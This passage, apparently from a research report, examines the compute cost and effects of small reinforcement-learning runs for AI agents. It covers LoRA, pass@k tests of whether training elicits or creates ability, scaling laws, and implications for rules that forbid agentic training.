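Reward design can fail in less obvious ways. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) tried penalizing invalid actions, very long replies and planning too often, but in many cases the agents responded by giving up planning altogether. Verma went through five versions of a search agent while trying to keep it from collapsing, and also tried a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench tasks. The first attempt on those tasks collapsed, and later versions were stable but didn't learn.

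Vattikonda and colleagues trained 1,370 configurations to find good settings. If the average one used only 10^18 FLOP, the search took more than 200 times the compute of the 6 × 10^18 FLOP run that it made possible. The best settings also depended on the model's starting point, so copying them isn't always simple. Concentrating on tasks of medium difficulty helped models without imitation training but hurt models that had it.

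Other cases show a smaller gap between the compute needed to discover a recipe and the compute needed to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues needed nine runs to compare their three main training sets with three seeds each. Those runs took roughly 1,500 to 3,600 GPU-hours in total, while repeating one takes 168 to 401. DeepSWE's failed runs may have used at least twice as much compute as its successful one.

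Final training runs also make up a minority of whole companies' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. These figures cover all kinds of training and measure money instead of FLOP, so they are only a rough guide to agentic reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the frontier save money by copying what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't.

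From these cases, we guess that discovering a recipe takes several to several hundred times as much compute as repeating it. The lower end applies when most of the recipe already exists. A developer who repeats a published recipe on the same starting model needs little more than the published GPU-hours and some testing. One who switches to a different model should expect at least a few failed runs.

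### Training only a small adapter

Developers can save memory by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on called an *adapter*. The most common kind is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). A layer normally multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. LoRA replaces W with W + B × A, and training changes only the thin matrices B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so the adapter contains 0.5 million.

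LoRA saves much more memory than compute. In *SRPO* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model needed 256 gigabytes for full fine-tuning and 68 to 78 with LoRA, which just fits on one 80-gigabyte H100. But the model still has to generate every rollout. LoRA mainly avoids calculating how the frozen weights should change, which is about half of the backward pass. This lowers the simple estimate of compute from 8 FLOP per parameter per token to about 6. The relative saving is even smaller for agents that re-read long transcripts.

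LoRA's performance relative to full training varies across studies. In *SRPO*, LoRA scored 1 to 4 points below full training on two tests, and full training kept its advantage on the hardest benchmarks. Laskar and colleagues found that LoRA did better than full training at tool calling. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) found a much larger loss with LoRA when models learned multi-step business procedures. On insurance claims, an AI judge scored task success at 2.10 with LoRA and 4.47 with full training. That study used supervised training, in which a model has to absorb a lot of new content.

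Reinforcement learning may need less trainable capacity. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning even at the lowest ranks. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that changes to the model of less than a kilobyte often came close to full training, but only with reinforcement learning and only on large models. A rough calculation makes the small size of these changes less surprising. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so the 10,240 scores in a run by Zhang and colleagues carry at most 1.3 kilobytes.

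There is less evidence for long agentic tasks. *Learning When to Plan* used adapters to train an 8-billion-parameter agent with reinforcement learning, and most experiments took 24 to 48 hours on eight H100s, or 192 to 384 H100-hours. So adapters make such runs possible on little hardware, but it remains unclear whether they match full training on work like software repair.

### Training on very few tasks

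A small set of tasks takes less work to prepare, but it doesn't make the run much smaller, because the model attempts each task more often, as it did in the Agents-A1 Team's run on 64 tasks. Zhang and colleagues went through their 512 tasks two and a half times.

Training on a small set of tasks also limits how much an agent improves on new ones. Vattikonda and colleagues trained on 24 WorkArena tasks, with three versions of each. After imitation, reinforcement learning raised the score by 7.0 points on new versions of those tasks but by only 2.4 points on new tasks, which is within the error. On MiniWoB++, with 99 training tasks, the gains were 12.0 and 6.6 points. Other differences between the benchmarks may explain part of why more of the gain carried over on MiniWoB++. Still, these results and the failed desktop run on 32 tasks suggest that training on a few dozen tasks can make an agent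 more reliable at those tasks without making it much better at others.

### Which of these costs fall over time?

The cost of a capable starting model falls the most, because one developer pays to train it and everyone else can download it. Yandex, for example, released its model under a license that lets anyone train it further. Agentic midtraining is also getting cheaper. According to Singhal and colleagues, *daVinci-Dev* (2026) matched the earlier Kimi-Dev's performance with fewer than half as many tokens.

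Developers also quickly adopt each other's environments and methods for building them. Jiang and colleagues trained in 526 environments from *Agent World Model*, and Yandex built its own with a similar method. Reused tasks can be faulty, though. Yandex found broken environments and unreliable tasks when it turned the original *Agent World Model* tasks into a test. Zhang and colleagues have published their audited tasks, training settings and audit software, so the next developer doesn't have to repeat that audit.

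Some of the preparation has to be repeated. Developers must check which tasks each new model sometimes solves, and often tune the training for it. Published tasks also become less useful as models improve. Of the 1,087 tasks in the audited collection, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 379 in all eight attempts before any training, so it would rarely have learned anything from them. A stronger model would solve more of the collection, and its developers would need harder tasks, which usually take longer to build and more compute to attempt.

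## Does a small run add ability, or bring out what the model already had?

Small runs seem mostly to bring out ability that the model already had. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. The starting model often solves just as many problems as the trained one if it gets hundreds of attempts. Agents that act over many steps may also gain some new ability, though the experiments are small.

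The answer matters for any rule that permits language models but forbids agents. If training only brings out ability, the starting model already has it, and forbidding the training run doesn't remove it. But a model that completes a long task reliably is much more useful, and possibly more dangerous, than one that completes it occasionally.

Researchers often call the two possibilities *elicitation* and *creation*. In elicitation, reinforcement learning makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. In creation, it teaches the model solutions that the starting model would practically never produce. The word "practically" is needed because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce almost any solution.

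### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual test compares pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, with pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and training changes the success rates like this:

| | Before training | After training |
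|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks | 50% | 90% |
| 35 tasks | 2% | 10% |
| 5 tasks | 2% | 0% |
| 20 tasks | 0% | 0% |
| **pass@1** | 20.8% | 39.5% |
| **pass@256** | 79.8% | 75.0% |

Pass@1 nearly doubles, but pass@256 falls. At a 2% success rate, 256 attempts already include at least one success 99.4% of the time, so raising the rate to 10% barely raises pass@256. Only progress on the last 20 tasks could raise it much, and the model made no progress on those.

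Pass@k can miss an ability when k, the number of attempts, is small. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so failing every attempt doesn't show that the model can't solve the task. Pass@k also assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt. Software tests can do that, but a user with 256 different answers to a research question may have no way to tell which is right.

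### The evidence from mathematics

The case for elicitation began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them once both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts.

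Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25, so guessing doesn't explain the result on that set.

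One reply is that these runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve more problems at large k, mainly in areas where the starting model solved few. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence about small runs.

Another reply is that ordinary training can't get started on the hardest problems, because a model learns nothing from GRPO when every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a remedy on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of each model's ability. Then they picked 10 problems that the model rarely solved and 10 just beyond its ability, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them, and ran GRPO. They did this three times. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while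 ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Training on a few solutions from a stronger model therefore seems to expand what a model can solve, which reinforcement learning alone did not do. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning.

### When coverage grows and when it shrinks

A larger experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), shows that neither position holds everywhere. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second version of the Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Each run had 200 steps of 8,192 attempts, or about 1.6 million attempts. That is 160 times as many as in the smallest coding run with a solid result, though each attempt in this experiment was a single reply instead of a long agent transcript.

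They then sampled 1,024 answers per problem. These are the results for the Qwen model:

| Test | pass@1: start | Math | Math and code | pass@1024: start | Math | Math and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 88.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 44.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 31.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 31.6% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
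| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

Pass@1 rose in every case, but pass@1024 rose in some cases and fell in others. The changes on the two AIME competitions mean little, because each has only 30 problems. After training on mathematics, the model no longer solved two AIME 2024 problems, but the starting model had solved one of them only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once.

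The results are different on BoxNet, a planning task with 100 problems in which the model must move boxes to their targets. The rise from 34% to 67% is far too large to be sampling luck. Gemma's coverage also rose, from 16% to 30%, even though its pass@1 fell. On one problem, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 afterwards, which is about as clear evidence as this kind of test can give that a model learned to solve a problem that was practically out of reach before.

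A trained model that solves problems the starting model couldn't may still not be using a new method. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, coverage can grow or shrink just because the model picks its existing strategies in different proportions. If a useful strategy was very rare and becomes common, many problems that seemed impossible become solvable. They also had an AI model sort answers to 240 questions by the strategy used. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers used a strategy missing from the starting model's answers to the same question, but some of those strategies may not be new, because the starting model gave only 16 answers per question. A strategy it uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers in 44% of cases.

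Training on one skill can also suppress another. After mathematics training, Qwen's score on a test of tool calls fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. In one example, the trained Qwen model made the correct call, then invented further conversation and called the tool again, which made the answer wrong. Supervised training on mathematics did more damage, lowering Gemma's scores on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen's on ten.

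### Do agents gain more than single answers do?

Agents might be an exception, because they can combine steps in ways that repeated guessing cannot. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must look up the director and then use that name in a second search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a simple search tool. The training run was small, with ten passes over 200 questions and 8 attempts per question in each pass, or 16,000 attempts in total.

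Each model had 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that need two dependent searches. The starting model solved 77 and the trained one 81, with five questions gained and one lost. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about one time in five. On 100 questions with two independent searches, the trained model again gained five and lost one. Across both sets it gained ten and lost two, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 4% of the time. This suggests that training added some ability, but the result comes from one trained model, and the starting model may solve some of the gained questions about once in a hundred attempts, which 64 attempts could miss.

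Oddly, pass@1 on the dependent searches fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as the model losing some reliability while becoming able to solve a wider range of questions, but they conclude that training mainly shifted it towards strategies it already had. A model trained to imitate expert transcripts for the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the dependent-search questions.

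In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on four multi-step tasks. The trained models kept their lead over the original models as the number of attempts grew, but the lead depended on having enough turns. The table shows pass@8 for the 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO.

| Task | All turns allowed | A quarter of the turns |
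|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | 61.6% → 72.4% | 30.3% → 28.7% |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 48.3% → 59.0% | 34.0% → 29.2% |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 26.4% → 30.2% | 3.0% → 2.5% |
| InterCode-SQL (databases) | 33.5% → 46.0% | 23.1% → 23.1% |

Zhu and colleagues also put the starting model and the trained model in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid situations, so its individual steps were no better than before. But when the researchers inserted a mistake into the previous step, the trained model chose the better action about two thirds of the time. After such a mistake, it finished 38.5% of programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model.

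So the agents mostly learned to recover from errors. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning shows a model the consequences of its own mistakes, while successful transcripts mostly show it other models' successes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that this classic argument for learning by interaction doesn't obviously apply to a language model that can't revise what it has written. But a coding agent can read the error message and edit the file again.

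### When does an ability count as new?

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call the set of behaviors that a model can practically produce within a finite budget its *accessible support*. They define elicitation as training that changes the probabilities of those behaviors, and creation as training that adds new behaviors to that set.

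Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalizes drift from the starting model. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for an answer y is proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where p₀ is the starting model's probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the starting model gave that answer once in 10,000 attempts, the trained model gives it 69% of the time. If the starting model gave it once in a billion attempts, the trained model still almost never does. A large and sudden gain can therefore be pure elicitation.

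The formula describes an ideal end point, and real runs can differ from it. SA-SWE-32B, for example, had no drift penalty. A real run also has to sample the rare answer before rewarding it, and a small run is unlikely to sample an answer with a probability of one in 10,000.

Under this definition, the training method alone doesn't show whether a model gained a new ability. Reinforcement learning can bring out an ability the model already had, and supervised training can create one if its examples contain something the model couldn't have produced. A higher score alone isn't evidence of a new ability either. The definition gives no single dividing line, because the answer depends on the budget. Solving the BoxNet problem that Gemma failed 1,024 times counts as a new ability with a budget of 1,024 attempts, but it might not with a budget of a million. Li and Liu accept this and say that their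 concept has no unique estimator.

For policy, the sensible limit on attempts is the number a determined user could afford. Anyone who can check the results already has access to an ability that takes a hundred attempts to appear, but not to one that takes a billion.

### Rewards that teach nothing

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's score even when the rewards don't depend on whether its answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

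Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model mathematics. According to the researchers, GRPO's clipping favors what the model already tends to do. This model tended to work through problems by writing code, and its answers were more often correct when it did. Training made it write code more often.

The result concerns short mathematics answers and mainly one family of models, so it may not carry over to agents. Still, it suggests repeating any small run with random rewards as a control. The random bonuses that Wu and colleagues tried were only a partial control, because the model still got correct rewards from the software tests.

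### Similar gains without reinforcement learning

If small runs mostly bring out ability the model already had, other methods should bring it out too. For coding agents they do, and some of these methods need no training. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, describes raising an 8-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench from 0% to 24% by changing only its scaffold. The model often misspelled function names when it called tools. Matching each name to the closest real one raised the score to 7%. Adding missing closing tags to tool calls raised it to 14%, and similar repairs brought it to 24%. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, so the same repairs would help them less.

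Supervised training can also take very little compute. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, the starting model of SA-SWE-32B and DeepSWE, to imitate transcripts from a stronger open model, GLM-4.5-Air. To make a transcript without needing tests, they pointed GLM-4.5-Air at a random function in a working code repository and told it that there was a bug nearby. It usually found something to improve, then wrote a description of the change. In a second attempt, it tried to reproduce the change from the description alone.

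The table gives their costs, which include generating the transcripts, and compares them with the two reinforcement-learning runs. All prices assume $2 per H100-hour.

| Training | Cost | H100-hours | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | 24.4% |
| Imitation, 400 transcripts | $75 | 38 | 33.5% |
| Imitation, 1,500 transcripts | $280 | 140 | 38.9% |
| Imitation, 7,400 transcripts | $1,382 | 691 | 44.0% |
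| Imitation, 16,000 transcripts | $2,987 | 1,494 | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, SA-SWE-32B | $9,202 | 4,601 | 39.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, DeepSWE | $18,360 | 9,180 | 42.2% |

Imitation on 1,500 transcripts matched SA-SWE-32B using about a thirtieth of the chip time. With a stronger teacher, GLM-4.6, the best model reached 49.5%. Each imitation score averages three training seeds, and the standard deviations for the four sizes shown are about one point.

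The comparison makes imitation look somewhat better than it should, because someone had to train the teacher first. The teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, has 110 billion parameters and scores 50.5%, and a student rarely does much better than its teacher. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues also tested only on SWE-bench Verified. They used issue descriptions from that benchmark as formatting examples, though they say the training data contains nothing about the benchmark's bugs or fixes.

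Most surprisingly, training on up to 7,400 transcripts worked as well when the second attempt had failed to reproduce the first change as when it had succeeded. The paper's explanation is that early gains come from skills like finding one's way around a repository and turning a request into an edit, which a failed attempt also demonstrates. Training on 400 transcripts probably showed the model how to use what it already knew rather than teaching it to program, but a pass@k comparison would be needed to confirm that.

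### What reliability is worth over fifty steps

Even if a run adds no new ability, it can change which tasks an agent is useful for. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability s. The agent then finishes the task with probability s⁵⁰.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
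| 90% | 0.5% | 580 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 38 |
| 98% | 36.4% | 7 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 4 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 1 |

If an agent must get 50 steps in a row right, raising its success rate per step from 95% to 99% makes it almost eight times as likely to finish, from about 8% to about 61%. A user would find that the agent usually completes a task it used to rarely complete. Pass@256 would hardly change, because both versions would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so by that test the run added nothing.

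Real agents don't fail at the first mistake, and the results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that recovery is what improves. This is easy to include. If the agent makes a mistake in 5% of steps and repairs half of them, its effective success rate per step is 97.5%, and it finishes 28% of the time. If it learns to repair 80% of its mistakes, it finishes 61% of the time, though its individual steps are no better than before. (This ignores the extra turns that repairs take, which is why a tight limit on turns can wipe out the gain.)

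### What this means for a rule against agents

When attempts are cheap, harmless and easy to check, a user can get most of what a forbidden training run would add by paying for more attempts. For example, a user with the 95% model can run it 38 times and keep the attempt that passes the tests. Much software work meets these conditions, as does searching one's own copy of a program for security flaws. A rule that permits the starting model therefore in effect permits these uses, though each success costs more.

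Many other tasks allow only one attempt. An agent can't send the same persuasive email 38 times, or retry a payment after the bank has frozen the account. Repeated attempts can't make up for low reliability on these tasks, so a ban on the training run would have more effect. But a small run may also help less with them than its benchmark gains suggest. If it mainly teaches an agent to recover from mistakes, it does little for tasks in which the first mistake is final.

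A rule aimed only at reinforcement learning would also be easy to avoid. Imitation improved Qwen3-32B more than either reinforcement-learning run did, and a developer can improve the scaffold without any training. A regulator checking whether a permitted model is already close to being a forbidden agent will understate the risk if the model gets only one plain attempt per task. A better test would use a good scaffold, many attempts, and a few hundred dollars of supervised training.

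## What does more reinforcement learning buy?

More reinforcement learning usually raises scores, but with diminishing returns. On many published curves, going from 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours raises the score about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Small agentic runs are at the start of these curves, where scores climb fastest and researchers have taken the fewest measurements.

Leading developers use far more than a few thousand GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 100,000 on one model in 2025, and by 2026 at least one company had put several times as much compute into later training as had gone into the model it started from. The extra training seems to let models handle longer tasks and reach a higher final level of performance, but that doesn't mean the first few thousand hours achieve little.

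### A law with a ceiling

The largest public study of the question, by Khatri and colleagues, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, which have about 2.5 times the H100's peak rate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured the share of successful attempts on 1,000 other problems, with 16 attempts at each. Most runs took between 3,500 and 16,000 GPU-hours, and one took 100,000. The model answered each problem in a single reply without tools, so the results may not carry over to agents.

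They found that the success rate R after an amount of compute C follows an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R₀ is the starting success rate.
- A is the *ceiling*, the rate that the run approaches but never passes.
- C_mid is the *midpoint*, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B is the *steepness*. The higher it is, the more of the gain arrives close to the midpoint.

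At a tenth of the midpoint compute, C_mid / C is 10, so the model has made 1 / (1 + 10^B) of its total gain. That is 9% if B is 1 and 1% if B is 2.

| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of total gain, B = 1 | Share of total gain, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Half | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Equal | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Double | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Ten times | 90.9% | 99.0% |

In the larger runs, B ranged from 1.09 to 2.44 and was usually close to 2. Taken literally, the law therefore implies that a run at a tenth of the midpoint achieves almost nothing.

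Khatri and colleagues designed the law to forecast long runs from shorter ones, and it did this well. They fitted it to the first half of the 100,000-hour run, and the second half closely followed the forecast towards a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, was fitted to the same data and predicted that the model would eventually solve everything. Repeating one of the smaller runs three times moved the fitted ceiling by no more than 1.5 points either way.

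### The range the law leaves out

Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits, although that range matters most for small runs. They did so because the success rate climbs quickly and almost linearly during roughly the first pass through the problems before settling onto the sigmoid. Less stable recipes can also stall early for a while, which would distort the fit.

Based on the chips' peak arithmetic throughput, 1,500 GB200-hours is about 3,800 H100-hours. Zhang and colleagues' runs on Qwen3.5-9B took the equivalent of 420 to 1,000 H100-hours, well inside the excluded range. Training SA-SWE-32B took 4,601 H100-hours, only just outside it.

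Counting attempts puts the small runs even earlier. A standard step in the mathematics study had 768 attempts, so the first test, after 100 steps, came after 76,800. SA-SWE-32B's whole run had 64,000 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B's had 10,240. Both would have ended before Khatri and colleagues took their first measurement. (An agent's attempt is much longer than a mathematics answer, so neither comparison is exact.)

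The sigmoid probably understates the gain this early. The standard run had a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.92. The formula gives 27% of the total gain at 1,500 hours but only 1.2% at 254 hours. If the success rate rose in a straight line up to 1,500 hours, the model would have made 4.5% of the total gain by 254 hours, almost four times as much.

Khatri and colleagues found that including the early data hardly changes the fit for their longest run, but this is weak evidence about small runs. Each step of that run took about 13.5 GPU-hours, so the model was tested only once in the first 1,500 GPU-hours.

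### Leading early and finishing behind

Methods that look best on a small compute budget can fall behind on a large one. Answer length is the clearest example. When Khatri and colleagues raised the length limit from about 14K tokens to 32K, the performance ceiling rose from 61.0% to 64.5%, but the compute needed to make half of the gain rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. At 2,542 GPU-hours, the run with longer answers had made about 6% of its gain. Larger batches also slowed progress at first and raised the ceiling.

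Some recipes fail before they get near a ceiling. A version of GRPO modeled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers hit the length limit. A small technical change, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, but it made little difference once the rest of the recipe was good.

A recipe that learns quickly but fails at 6,000 GPU-hours is still a good choice for a run of 1,000. But results from small experiments may not hold in larger runs. SPROUT's lead over ordinary GRPO, for example, might grow or disappear with fifty times the compute. Agents also need long transcripts, so their learning curves may rise more slowly at first than those for short mathematics answers.

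The choice of model had a larger effect than most of the recipe changes. Llama-4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Scout's fitted ceiling was 71%.

### A law without a ceiling

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the middle of a sigmoid is nearly a straight line. Some researchers therefore use a simpler *log-linear* law:

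R(C) = R₀ + b × ln(C / C_ref)

Here every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, 0.69 × b, and there is no ceiling. C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score.

To compare the two laws, Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the first 200 steps of their runs on Qwen3-14B-Base, then trained for another 150 steps, which nearly doubled the compute. The table shows the fits for the run on mathematics and programming problems. LiveCodeBench tests programming and ACPBench tests planning.

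| Test | Gain per doubling (log-linear) | Compute at which predicted gain is zero (log-linear) | Ceiling (sigmoid) | Midpoint (sigmoid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 2.1 points | 50 GPU-hours | 90.4% | 590 GPU-hours |
| AIME 2024 | 6.6 points | 160 GPU-hours | 46.6% | 830 GPU-hours |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 points | 110 GPU-hours | 35.8% | 1,120 GPU-hours |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.3 points | 100 GPU-hours | 48.5% | 8,930 GPU-hours |
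| ACPBench | 3.9 points | 160 GPU-hours | 76.2% | 1,170 GPU-hours |

The two laws were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run on mathematics alone kept improving much as the log-linear law predicted. The run with added programming problems leveled off, as the sigmoid predicted, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores. Both laws gave good forecasts for mathematics but less reliable ones for programming and planning.

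A short run is often not enough to determine the ceiling on its score. For LiveCodeBench, Cheng and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured the same run in steps. The midpoint of the first fitted curve is beyond the end of the data, and the midpoint of the second is at step 57 of 200.

The log-linear law doesn't describe the smallest runs either. It predicts no gain at 50 to 160 GPU-hours and a loss below that, but the tool-use run by Xu and colleagues raised its model's score with 20 to 160 GPU-hours. The law must therefore fail somewhere in that range.

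No comparable curve exists for agents over a wide range of compute, but the scattered evidence points to falling returns. Later training added little in the coding runs by Wu and colleagues and by Golubev and colleagues, and it made Qwen3.5-9B worse when the tasks were faulty. In each case, the tasks or the training recipe could have been the limit, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### One bit per attempt

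Falling returns might have a deeper cause, which is that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information to learn from. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). (AIGI is the university's AI Governance Initiative.)

In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text, because training compares its prediction with the actual token. A vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most about 16 bits of information. Most tokens are fairly predictable once the model has learned some language, and Ord estimates that a typical one carries about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

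In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, the model learns at most one bit from a whole attempt. If it succeeds with probability p, the score carries on average

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%.

A mathematics answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. Long agentic tasks yield the least per token. Ord guesses that an agent might write a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half, which would yield less than one bit per million tokens. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

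SA-SWE-32B is well within that range. Its 64,000 scores carried at most 64,000 bits of information, or 8 kilobytes, from up to 2.1 billion tokens. At 3 bits per token, the same number of tokens of pretraining text would have carried about 100,000 times as much.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may use only part of what pretraining offers. He adds that scores for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a repair worked, for example, helps more than knowing the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board.

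### Why so few bits can be enough

That last caveat is the main reply to the argument. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, which trained models by changing less than a kilobyte of parameters, argues that k attempts at a problem provide at most k useful bits, but that those bits are cleanly separated from irrelevant information. By contrast, most of what a model absorbs when it imitates text has no bearing on whether it solves the task.

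*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay that began from agreement with Ord, develops the same idea. Its main evidence compares two training objectives on the same text. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts provides information on every token, while reinforcement learning on those attempts provides one score for each attempt. Imitation does worse in practice, though it would win easily if the number of bits determined the result. The essay also notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which is practically impossible in pretraining.

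The results from Golubev and colleagues are consistent with this, since reinforcement learning added about twice as many points as imitating the model's own successes. But the reinforcement learning came after the imitation and ran for many rounds, so this wasn't a controlled test.

Singling out one strategy among about a thousand equally likely ones takes only 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A model that can already search a repository, edit a file and run tests may need little additional information to do these things in a sensible order. Learning a programming language from nothing would take far more. According to the blog essay, reinforcement learning works when the desired behavior is only a few bits away from what the model already does, and developers use midtraining to bring it that close.

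Reinforcement learning provides few bits of information, which is still a disadvantage when a better source is available, as the low-compute imitation runs on Qwen3-32B showed. Transcripts from a stronger model carry far more information per token, and evidently enough of it was useful.

Ord and his critics also both predict that reinforcement learning will improve a model on the tasks it trains on and little else. Ord thinks this narrowness explains how the technique can succeed while providing so little information. The small runs support the prediction so far, since SA-SWE-32B's gains outside software repair were within the margin of error.

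### Training longer or thinking longer

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a second paper by Ord, compares two ways to raise a model's score. A developer can do more reinforcement learning, or let the finished model write more tokens on each problem, which takes more *inference* compute (the computing used to run a model after training).

OpenAI published charts showing how the score of o1, its first reasoning model, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition rose with inference compute and with reinforcement learning. With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart that also covers o3, o1's successor, shows a rise from 26% to 88%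 over a 10,000-fold increase.

Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning seems to come from making longer answers useful. In one pair of Anthropic models that Ord examined, reinforcement learning noticeably improved performance at a fixed answer length, but the model gained much more from its new ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. The effect is milder in small agentic runs. SA-SWE-32B learned to take more turns per attempt, so part of its gain requires more compute each time the model is used.

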